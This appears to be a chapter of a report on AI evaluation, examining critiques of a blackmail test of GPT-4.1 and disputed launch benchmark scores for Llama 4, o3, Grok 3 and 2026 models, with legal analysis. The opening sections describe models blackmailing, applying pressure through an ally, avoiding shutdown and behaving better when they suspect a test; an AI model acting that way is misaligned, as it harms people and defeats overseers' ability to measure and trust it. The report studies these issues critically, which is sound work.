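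The setup may nudge the model in several ways. The evaluators tell the model that working independently is a strength and that it shouldn't wait for confirmation. They ask it to consider how the situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and they give it a scratchpad that supposedly nobody else will read. A high blackmail rate might therefore reflect these cues more than any stable tendency of the model.

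Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute made this criticism more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They argued that many scheming studies also rely on anecdotes, lack formal hypotheses and control conditions, and neglect the possibility that nothing unusual is happening.

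A later experiment, which AI agents planned and ran with GPT-4.1, added some controls that the blackmail test had lacked. The agents first removed the sentence that praises independent work, then a larger group of similar cues. The blackmail rate didn't fall either time, which counts against the simplest version of the charge. But the first trial kept the instruction not to wait for confirmation, and the request to think about continued goals is a separate cue that might matter more.

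The prompt did seem to affect how the model blackmailed. In a small sample, direct threats fell from 80% to 56% when the cues were removed. The agents followed up with 40 runs of each of three prompts: the original, one without the cues, and one with a neutral sentence of similar length in their place. The neutral version was a control in case any change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

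The investigation found that small prompt changes could lead GPT-4.1 to use more indirect methods, such as asking a trusted ally to apply the pressure. The test's built-in scoring missed these cases because it counted blackmail only when the model mentioned the affair in an email to the victim. An evaluator could change a few words, see the test's blackmail rate fall, and wrongly conclude that the new prompt had made the model safer. This part of the criticism is correct, but here the scoring error makes the model look safer than it is.

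Anthropic acknowledged when it published its blackmail tests that it had deliberately left the models few options and knew of no such case in real use. The artificial scenario still suits the tests' purpose, which was to find out whether models would ever blackmail. A single genuine case is enough to show that, just as one successful break-in shows that a model can hack. The prompt can't be the whole explanation for the blackmail, because many of Anthropic's own models almost never do it in the same scenario. Some of them may have recognised a well-known test, though, so their low rates don't prove that they would behave well in real use.

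The 70% rate still describes only one model in one extreme situation. It doesn't estimate how often GPT-4.1 would blackmail someone at work, and it doesn't support a claim about the product as shipped or an average over ordinary prompts. A high rate also isn't enough to establish why a model behaves as it does. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined a Palisade Research test in which models avoided being shut down, it had to do a lot of work to tell competing explanations apart.

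Researchers who search for alarming scenarios also face the winner's curse. Suppose a team writes 20 scenarios and runs each 40 times, and the model has a 5% chance of misbehaving in any run. The worst-looking scenario will show misconduct in about 12% of its runs on average, purely by chance. The team can correct this by rerunning the chosen scenario and publishing the new rate instead of the original, along with the number of scenarios it tried. This kind of selection can't turn a true rate of 5% into 70%, but it could easily make a rare behaviour look two or three times as common as it is.

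Staging can also lower the measured rate of misconduct. In 9% of cases in xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned that it might be in a test, and xAI notes that the model may also have suspected this without saying so. Some of the scenarios were extreme; in one, the company using the model intentionally floods a village. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a more realistic scenario could reveal more misconduct, even if its prompt contains fewer nudges.

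## Disputed launch scores for Llama 4, o3, Grok 3 and the models of 2026

Developers publish their most visible scores on the day they announce a model, when outsiders have had little or no time to repeat the tests. In several launches since December 2024, readers could reasonably misunderstand what a score measured. The table sorts the disputes by what the headline number left out.

| Disputed score | What the headline left out | What a careful reader could find that day |
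|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | The score belonged to another model | A mention of an "experimental chat version" |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Far more computing, a different model from the one later released, and perhaps another harness | A second, much lower score, but few details of the settings |
| Grok 3 on AIME 2025 | 64 attempts per question for one company's models | Single-attempt scores for Grok 3, but no 64-attempt score for its rival |
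| Services that route between models | Several models behind one name | Only what the service discloses |
| Coding tables of September 2026 | Separate tests, perhaps with unequal effort on rivals' models | The origin of rivals' scores, in some companies' notes |

### Llama 4 Maverick and its experimental version

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores, s. On the scale normally used for such ratings,

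P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance for its cost and cited an LMArena score of 1417, which the same sentence credited to "an experimental chat version". A careful reader could therefore tell at launch that the score belonged to a variant of Maverick, but not how the variant differed or how the downloadable model would score. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the variant's name on LMArena ended in "Experimental". That label could just as well have meant an early build of the same model.

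Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, used the wording of the launch post to explain the difference and called the results "fake". Meta had also used the variant's score in a chart comparing models by cost and performance, although nobody could download that variant.

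LMArena responded on 8 April that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the variant was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also released more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers that voters had judged. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the variant's answers as longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the model Meta had released, which came 32nd. It placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

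Meta first explained that it experiments with many versions of its models. Heise online notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on hosting services that had not finished setting up the models. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reports that the denial followed an unverified post by someone claiming to work at Meta. Faulty hosting can lower a score, as Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond showed, but it doesn't explain why Meta advertised one model with another model's score.

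In a podcast interview a few weeks later, quoted by Willison, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top. He said the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning, and he presented this as a reason to distrust leaderboards.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results had been "fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If the team did this on benchmarks other than LMArena, there may have been no single model that could match all of Meta's published scores for Llama 4.

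### Private variants and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the experimental Maverick was one of many variants Meta had tested privately on LMArena. It identified 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in March alone, and another 16 on LMArena's leaderboard for models that process images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March. LMArena let developers test such variants under anonymous names and did not publish the scores of those they chose not to release.

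The winner's curse applies to private variants as well as prompts, but Singh and colleagues' simulation of it in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is unconvincing. They say in one place that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores instead of Arena data. The objection is fair, because the expected gain is proportional to the assumed spread.

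Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena without saying that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores give no evidence of a difference in quality. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can keep the 1069 and discard the 1052 gains 17 points by chance.

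The published margins, roughly ±21 points, imply a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the highest scorer among 27 equally good variants would be expected to score about 22 points too high. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. The two figures are broadly compatible because scores based on more votes are less noisy. A 22-point advantage raises the chance of winning a vote only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

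Developers who submit several versions of a model can gain from real differences between the versions as well as from luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that they had considered good enough to release. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is useful. But a version can be better at winning votes without being better at other work. New votes will correct a lucky score but not one raised by tuning a model to voters' tastes, because the new voters probably share those tastes.

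LMArena also said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The experimental Maverick had been an exception weeks earlier. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that LMArena's reply did not address the selection problem. He wanted a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores.

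The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy known only to a few favoured companies, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena's systems could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. In April 2024, Willison mentioned a documented policy on anonymous testing, which supports LMArena's claim that the policy was public. However, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, so the earlier wording evidently hadn't made this clear.

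Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models was appearing in fewer votes than its rivals. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and the identical-copy experiment does not depend on their motives.

Private variants can also bring a developer more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts drawn from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard is unknown.

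In response to the paper, LMArena planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Meta's 27 variants would have triggered the rule if Meta had tested them in parallel, but a developer testing exactly ten would not. The plan did not include the paper's first recommendation, to publish every variant's score permanently.

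### o3 on FrontierMath

The o3 dispute also involved a model that customers never received, but the computing budget and the harness may have mattered as much as the model. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, most of which it keeps private. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, months before releasing it, it claimed the model could solve more than 25% of these problems. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published results for the released model, which solved about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) treats the discrepancy as a reason to examine AI benchmarks more closely.

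According to Dataconomy, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said o3 achieved the higher score with "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. A careful reader could therefore have expected about 10% in ordinary use. But Chen's phrase leaves out how many attempts the model had, how long it could think and what harness it used.

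Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. This access made the score harder for outsiders to trust until someone had tested the model on questions OpenAI hadn't seen, though it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

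The first explanation for the gap is that OpenAI changed the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested in December. OpenAI also described the released model as smaller, according to The Decoder, and had tuned it for chat and other products. These statements concern the preview that ARC Prize tested, but OpenAI announced the FrontierMath score in the same month and probably used a similar version.

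OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released product did not offer the preview's level of computing. ARC Prize's December results suggest how large the difference could be, though on another benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* lists two runs of the preview on 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test than the puzzle games described above. The preview scored 82.8% with six samples per puzzle, at an estimated cost of $66,772, and 91.5% with 1,024 samples, for about $760,000. If the FrontierMath run used a similar amount of computing to the second run, few customers could have afforded to repeat it.

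Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests two further explanations. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness or tested a different set of questions. An early version of the benchmark had 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

The choice of questions can explain only part of the difference between the scores. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if the larger set included all of the original 180 problems, and all 29 correct answers were among them, the model would have scored only 16% on the smaller set. It needed at least 46 correct answers to exceed 25%. Some combination of a different model, more computing and a better harness must account for the rest.

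A similar gap for o3-mini suggests that the change of model was not the only cause. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses OpenAI's score of 32% for o3-mini at high reasoning effort with a Python tool, whereas Epoch AI measured 11%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of either gap came from the harness and how much from compute, because that would require running the same model while varying each separately.

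OpenAI's December claim may well have been accurate for the system it tested, but readers who took 25% as a forecast for the model they could soon buy overestimated its score by a factor of about two and a half.

### Grok 3 and the vote over 64 answers

In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart that appeared to show its models ahead of OpenAI's on the mathematics test AIME 2025. Here the missing information was the number of attempts. xAI's highest scores used "consensus at 64", in which a model answers each question 64 times and the evaluator marks only its most common answer. The score for OpenAI's o3-mini did not use this method. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the figures:

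| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 86.6% | Not shown |

On AIME, o3-mini leads Grok 3 mini by 4.6 points and Grok 3 by 9.3 when each model gets one attempt per question. Both xAI models score higher than o3-mini if they alone are allowed to choose answers by a vote across multiple attempts. Each AIME exam has 15 questions, so Grok 3's apparent lead of 6.7 points amounts to one question per exam.

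A vote selects the model's most common answer, whereas in hacking tests one success among repeated attempts is enough. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and a wide range of other answers the rest of the time. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but a vote over 64 attempts is right about 98% of the time. If the two percentages are reversed, the vote is right less than 2% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right and hurts on the others. The size of the gain differs between models, as the table shows, so readers couldn't have estimated o3-mini's missing score from Grok 3's.

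xAI did publish its own single-attempt scores, so readers could see that the vote had raised them. But the chart invited a comparison between unlike numbers, and an OpenAI employee publicly objected. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too. Tech Edition (2025) notes that OpenAI's charts had mainly compared its own models with one another. A company that gives extra attempts to one of its own models can still exaggerate its progress, but it doesn't put a competitor at a disadvantage. An independent researcher later produced a chart with a 64-answer vote for nearly every model.

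xAI could have made a reasonable case without the vote. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini, running in its usual mode, outperformed o3-mini at high effort on the previous year's AIME questions, on GPQA and on the coding test LiveCodeBench.

### Services that route between models

In June 2026, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, complained that rankings compare single models with services that route requests among several models. A router selects a model based on the content of each request, so the M in B(M, H, e) can change from one question to the next while the name on the leaderboard stays the same.

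Suppose that model A solves 90% of mathematics questions and 50% of coding questions, and model B does the reverse. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, both score 70%. A service that always sends a question to the stronger model scores 90%, although neither model has improved. Someone comparing that 90% with a single open model's 75% would conclude that the open model was weaker than A and B, even though it scores higher overall than either.

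Customers may reasonably prefer the routed service, and its score fairly describes what they would get. But the comparison misleads people who want to know how good the underlying models are, or how far open models trail closed ones. Routing is also harder to notice than a vote over 64 answers because it does not necessarily use more computing power per question. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether they are testing one model or several unless the service names the model behind each answer.

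### The coding tables of September 2026

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first days of September 2026, and their launch scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE looked close. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie (2026) compared the announcements in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* and found that each company had assembled its table partly from numbers that others had published, and that the four scores did not come from one controlled experiment.

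DeepSWE has a fairly strict public leaderboard. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains that the benchmark's 113 problems cover five programming languages and that people wrote them for it instead of taking them from existing fixes. Epoch AI reports that all current entries use mini-SWE-agent at a stated reasoning effort and run the full set four times. Meta's 75.4% came from its own run with mini-SWE-agent at maximum effort, according to Tenten's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 coding benchmark*. The harness had the same name as the leaderboard's, but the score was not a leaderboard entry and nobody independent had run the test.

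The order of the top three launch scores in September means little, because they were only 1.7 points apart and the benchmark's margins are wider than that. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from June, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 70% with a margin of 4 points, and GPT-5.5 a score of 67% with a margin of 6. Claude Fable 5.1's launch score was lower than the June score of the model it replaced, which more likely reflects noise or different settings than a loss of ability.

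Readers could discover some of this on launch day. Google explained in its methodology notes that its rivals' DeepSWE scores came from the public leaderboard and that most other outside scores were the developers' own. Meta gave similar information. Marie inferred from the numbers in OpenAI's table that some scores were borrowed. For example, its Terminal-Bench 4.0 row repeats four scores from Anthropic's table and adds one of Google's.

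Marie's concern is unequal effort, when a company searches for the best configuration of its new model but uses older results or lower reasoning settings for its rivals. The DeepSWE leaderboard has a separate entry for each reasoning effort, so a company that borrows scores from it also chooses which entry represents a rival. Marie doesn't object to borrowing itself, since a rival's published score may be fairer than a rerun by a competitor who doesn't know how to get the best from the model.

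The clearest sign of incompatible tests is that companies published different scores for the same model on benchmarks with the same name. Marie gives three examples from two other agent benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | In Anthropic's table | In Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

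Unequal effort is a poor explanation for the AutomationBench scores. Meta had no reason to make its competitors look better, yet its table gives both competitors' models, including Anthropic's own, far higher scores than Anthropic's table does. Differences in benchmark version, tools, budgets or scoring rules seem more likely. On OSWorld 2.0, Meta's lower figure for Claude Opus 5 fits the pattern Marie warns about, but one example can't show whether Meta put less effort into a rival's model or used a different setup. His evidence that the tables mixed results from different tests is stronger than his evidence that anyone held down a competitor's score.

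Unequal score selection can also favour competitors. When xAI launched Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it compared the model with others on ten benchmarks, using the best self-reported or public score it could find for each competitor. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) counted seven benchmarks on which a competitor scored highest. The scores still came from different setups, and using the highest available ones probably overstated some competitors' results.

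## When tuning becomes misrepresentation

As far as anyone outside knows, the companies in these launch disputes really obtained the scores they printed. A genuine result can still misrepresent a model if it leads readers to believe something false about it. The case against an undisclosed, tuned score has four premises:

1. Readers take the score as a claim about the named model.
2. The score depended on tuning that they could neither infer nor reproduce.
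3. A reasonable reader who knew about the tuning would conclude something materially different.
4. The publisher knew this, or should have known it.

Therefore, the score misrepresents the model.

If the first three premises hold, the score misleads people. If the fourth also holds, the publisher is responsible. Some writers don't require the fourth. Gringras and Salahshoor, for example, use "misrepresentation" in the title of their audit of academic papers, but explain that they mean a mismatch between claims and tests, not bad faith. But when applied to a company, the word is usually an accusation, so it makes sense to require the fourth premise in that case.

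### An objection to each premise

A developer can answer the first premise by saying that customers buy whole systems. Someone who pays for Claude Code uses the model and the harness together and needs a score for the pair. This answer works when customers can get the system the developer tested, but not for the experimental Maverick or the o3 preview, which nobody could buy. It also doesn't help a customer who plans to put the model in a different harness. If a developer means the score to describe the whole system, it can label the score that way.

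Many readers probably forget the setup, because researchers themselves leave it out. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. In their view, a capability claim that omits the setup describes only one test configuration.

The usual objection to the second premise is that everyone tunes and readers expect it. If tuning added the same number of points to every model, it would indeed cancel out of any comparison. But the gains differ. Write m for a model's score under a common setup and u for the points that its developer's tuning adds. The published lead is then

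(m₁ − m₂) + (u₁ − u₂)

Suppose readers know that tuning adds 8 points to a score on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between developers. The average cancels when two developers' scores are compared, but the difference between their gains has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. If the gains are independent and normally distributed and readers know nothing else about the models, there is a 29% chance that a model with a published lead of 4 points is the weaker one. Readers who know that everyone tunes therefore have reason to distrust the lead, but they don't know in which direction to correct it.

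Readers often can't look up the missing details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes "harness drift", in which papers report results from different harnesses under the same benchmark name without specifying which harness they used. Repeating such a test can cost thousands of dollars per model.

Tuning sometimes makes no real difference, which is why the argument needs the third premise. None of the eight GPQA Diamond launch scores that Epoch AI checked differed significantly from its own result, so an undisclosed prompt probably misled few people about those models. However, the size of a score change is a poor guide to whether it is material. A three-point gain can reverse the order of two close models, while a ten-point gain may not matter to someone choosing a model that leads by 30. A developer that calls the effect of tuning negligible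 should have a score without the tuning to prove it.

An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that some errors are honest mistakes. A hosting company may cut answers short without telling the evaluator, and xAI mistakenly believed for a time that its refusal tests had covered six languages. But "should have known" requires only the checks that a competent evaluator would make, and good intentions are not a complete defence. *One prompt is not enough* compares choosing the best prompt with "p-hacking", in which well-meaning researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked, without realising that this inflates the result. A small research group might not know about this bias, but a large developer with a team of evaluation specialists should.

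The fourth premise can also become true later. xAI published a correction when it found its language error. If it had kept quoting the old figures as six-language results, an honest mistake would have become a misrepresentation.

### The cases compared

The table applies the premises to scores from earlier sections. Some developers tuned the model itself or chose a special version of it instead of changing the prompt or harness, but the same argument applies.

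| Published score | 1. Read as the named model's? | 2. Tuning hidden? | 3. Material? | 4. Publisher knew? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, 1417 on LMArena | Yes | Mostly; a brief mention of an experimental version | Yes; the released model came 32nd | Yes | Misrepresents |
| o3, over 25% on FrontierMath | Yes | Mostly; few details of the settings | Yes; the released model got about 10% | Of the computing, yes; of later changes to the model, perhaps not | Misleading as a forecast; responsibility unclear |
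| Grok 3 ahead of o3-mini on AIME 2025 | Yes | Partly; single-attempt scores were available | Yes; the order reverses | Yes | Scores pass; the comparison misleads at a glance |
| Grok 4, 43% dishonesty | As the product's or the model's | Yes; no score without the instructions | Unknown | xAI knew the instructions helped | Passes for the product; unproven for the model |
| Grok 4 Fast, 47% dishonesty | As the product's | No | Yes; 21% with an extra line | Yes | Passes |
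| Gemini Ultra, 90.04% on MMLU | Yes | No; both methods in one table | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's September post | As model plus harness | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| ARC Prize's single column of ARC-AGI-3 scores | Yes | Yes, on that page | Yes | It should have | Misrepresents progress between models |
| GPQA Diamond launch scores | Yes | Often | No sign of it | Not needed | Passes |

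Maverick is the clearest case of misrepresentation. Meta mentioned an experimental version, but it put the score in a chart of cost and performance, where readers would assume that the tested model was available.

OpenAI announced o3's result months before releasing the model and may not yet have settled on the final version. But it knew how much compute it had used and could have reported that alongside the higher score.

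A large tuning effect does not by itself make a score misleading. *Augur* (2026), a paper about software for rehearsing reactions to product decisions, reports a bigger swing than any in the table. One fine-tuned model scored 0% on 11 test cases with a generic prompt and 73% (eight correct) with the prompt used in the finished application. The generic prompt led the models to propose actions outside the five permitted answers, so it mostly tested whether they knew the format. The paper gives both results and states that its headline figures use the application's prompt, so readers know which setup produced them, though they may doubt a result based on so few cases.

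Zhang and colleagues conclude that when the harness performs nearly all of the task, as it originally did on ComtradeBench, the score does not identify the model. Publishing the harness would let readers discover this problem, but it would not make the score a useful measure of any model.

### Harder examples

If a developer prints its tuned prompt in a footnote, others can repeat the test, so a headline that gives only the model's score is acceptable. But the footnote isn't enough if the developer used the prompt only for its own model and the headline announces a win over a rival. People who read only the headline will assume the comparison was fair, and even those who find the prompt won't know how many points it added.

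Publishing two scores and putting the higher one in the headline is harder to judge. A useful check is whether the headline would still be true with the lower score. Google's claim that Gemini Ultra had passed the human-expert level on MMLU would have been false with the lower score, so Google needed to state the method beside it. Google's technical report is acceptable because the comparison is easy to find there, but a slide with only the higher score and the human level would not be. The same check applies to ARC-AGI-3. Whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra comes first depends on the harness, so anyone who announces a winner needs to name the harness in the same sentence.

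If a safety score depends on a prompt that customers can remove, it may be accurate for people using the developer's own app but wrong for a business that writes its own instructions. If xAI had published only Grok 4 Fast's 21% dishonesty rate and not mentioned the extra prompt line behind it, business customers would have expected less than half the dishonesty they would get, and all four premises would have held. Anyone can remove any prompt from an open-weight model, so a score that relies on a prompt needs to be reported alongside a score measured without it.

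Unequal effort on a rival's model is different because both scores may be correct for their setups, and only the suggestion that the conditions were equal is false. If a developer's tuning adds 6 points to its own model, similar work would have added 6 to the rival's, and the published lead is 4, then the rival would be 2 points ahead with equal tuning. A developer that can't tune the rival's model equally well can use the rival's own published score, if the test is the same, or disclose that it tuned only one side. The developer knows how much work it did on each model, so it could not easily claim an honest mistake. Marie's evidence about the coding tables of September 2026 does not establish misrepresentation of this kind.

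The most serious example is when a developer runs a weak test for a dangerous skill and reports "no evidence of capability". When a careless test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the skill barely falls, but someone deciding whether to release the model will probably take the statement to mean much more than that. If the developer knew of stronger methods it could have used and leaves out how little it tried, the report misrepresents the model even though every word is accurate.

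Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* is a milder case because Meta disclosed its setup. The paper drew a broader conclusion about language models than its evidence supported, but the disclosure let Google quickly show how much the setup affected the results.

Academic papers can mislead in the same direction without any commercial motive. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a medical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes in its abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". In their example, news outlets then report that AI can't diagnose patients, and doctors and policymakers repeat the claim. They add that nobody knows whether a stronger setup would have changed the result of any particular study, so a reader can call such a conclusion unsupported without claiming that it is false.

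### The law on misleading claims

Two American laws closely resemble the four-premise test. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in general, while California's SB 53 covers a much narrower set of statements by developers of the most advanced models. The first column of legal rules below comes from a policy statement by the FTC (1983), and the second from the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

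| Premise | FTC deception standard | SB 53's ban on misleading statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How readers take the score | The meaning to a reasonable member of the intended audience | Applies only to statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or the developer's safety framework |
| 2. Hidden tuning | Includes omissions that make a claim misleading | Includes misleading as well as false statements |
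| 3. Material difference | Likely to affect a customer's choice or conduct | Requires the statement to be "materially" false or misleading, without defining the word |
| 4. Publisher's knowledge | Not a separate requirement | Exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable |

### The FTC standard and benchmark scores

Under the FTC's standard, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something material. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was deceived or that the seller intended to deceive, so an honest mistake can qualify. This makes the standard easier to meet than the four-premise test. The seller's knowledge can still matter, because the FTC presumes that missing information was material if the seller knew, or should have known, that customers needed it.

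The FTC also warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC (2016) later added that any necessary qualification in advertising must be prominent and unambiguous. Meta's brief mention of an experimental version would be a weak defence under these rules if customers had relied on the chart.

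Developers would have some good defences, though. The FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of its target audience, and software engineers know more about harnesses than the public does. The agency also accepts that omitting useful information isn't deceptive in itself, so publishing a score without describing the harness isn't automatically illegal. Someone would have to show that the omission created a false belief that was likely to affect a purchase. Vague boasts that customers don't take seriously are usually safe, but a percentage on a named test is specific enough to check.

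The FTC has already used Section 5 against exaggerated claims about AI. In comments to the agency, Sayyed (2026) cites its actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado as cases about AI performance. The Workado case is the closest to a dispute over a benchmark. The company advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. According to the agency, Workado had developed the tool to work well only on academic writing. This resembles presenting a score from one favourable setup as a general ability. However, there is no known FTC case about a language model's score on a public benchmark.

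In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, but it addresses a different problem, which is that companies may deceive users by secretly distorting their systems' answers for ideological purposes (FTC, 2026). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) notes that the proposal would create no new legal duties and relies on the existing deception test. Under the proposal, the further a company departs from what users expect, the more prominent its disclosure must be. The same principle would suit benchmark scores, since a score based on 64 attempts per question needs a clearer label than one based on a change of temperature. Most of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) notes that the only real enforcement case among them is an ordinary one about exaggerated claims for a conversational AI tool. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's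 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the statement as proposed.

Investors can also sue under securities law. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) discusses a suit against General Motors and its self-driving company Cruise, which had described its cars as both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4" autonomy. In March 2025, the court let investors pursue the "Level 4" claim because an engineering standard defines that term. It rejected the "fully driverless" claim because reasonable investors would have taken the phrase to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. The ruling did not decide whether Cruise was liable.

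By analogy, "64% on SWE-bench Verified" is easier to challenge than "excellent at coding", because the benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and tests. But the benchmark's name doesn't specify the harness or the effort. A developer that used an elaborate harness could truthfully say that it had followed the benchmark's definition, and the investors would have to argue that failing to disclose the harness was itself misleading.

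### SB 53 and claims about catastrophic risk

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, with some provisions starting in 2027, according to National Law Review. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

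The ban therefore doesn't cover an inflated coding or mathematics score unless the developer uses it to make a claim about catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Cyberattacks count if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a misleadingly low score on a test of autonomous hacking could fall under the ban, but one on a test of how well the model helps a human hacker might not, unless it supported a broader claim about risk.

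The ban could apply to a statement such as "no evidence of capability." Whether the developer broke the law would probably depend on the exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely trusted a careless test would meet the first condition but might not meet the second, which is close to a "should have known" standard. A developer that had tried the standard elicitation methods and kept a record of the failures would be in a much stronger position.

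The legislature weakened the rule before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. Only developers above the revenue threshold face the penalty, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers.

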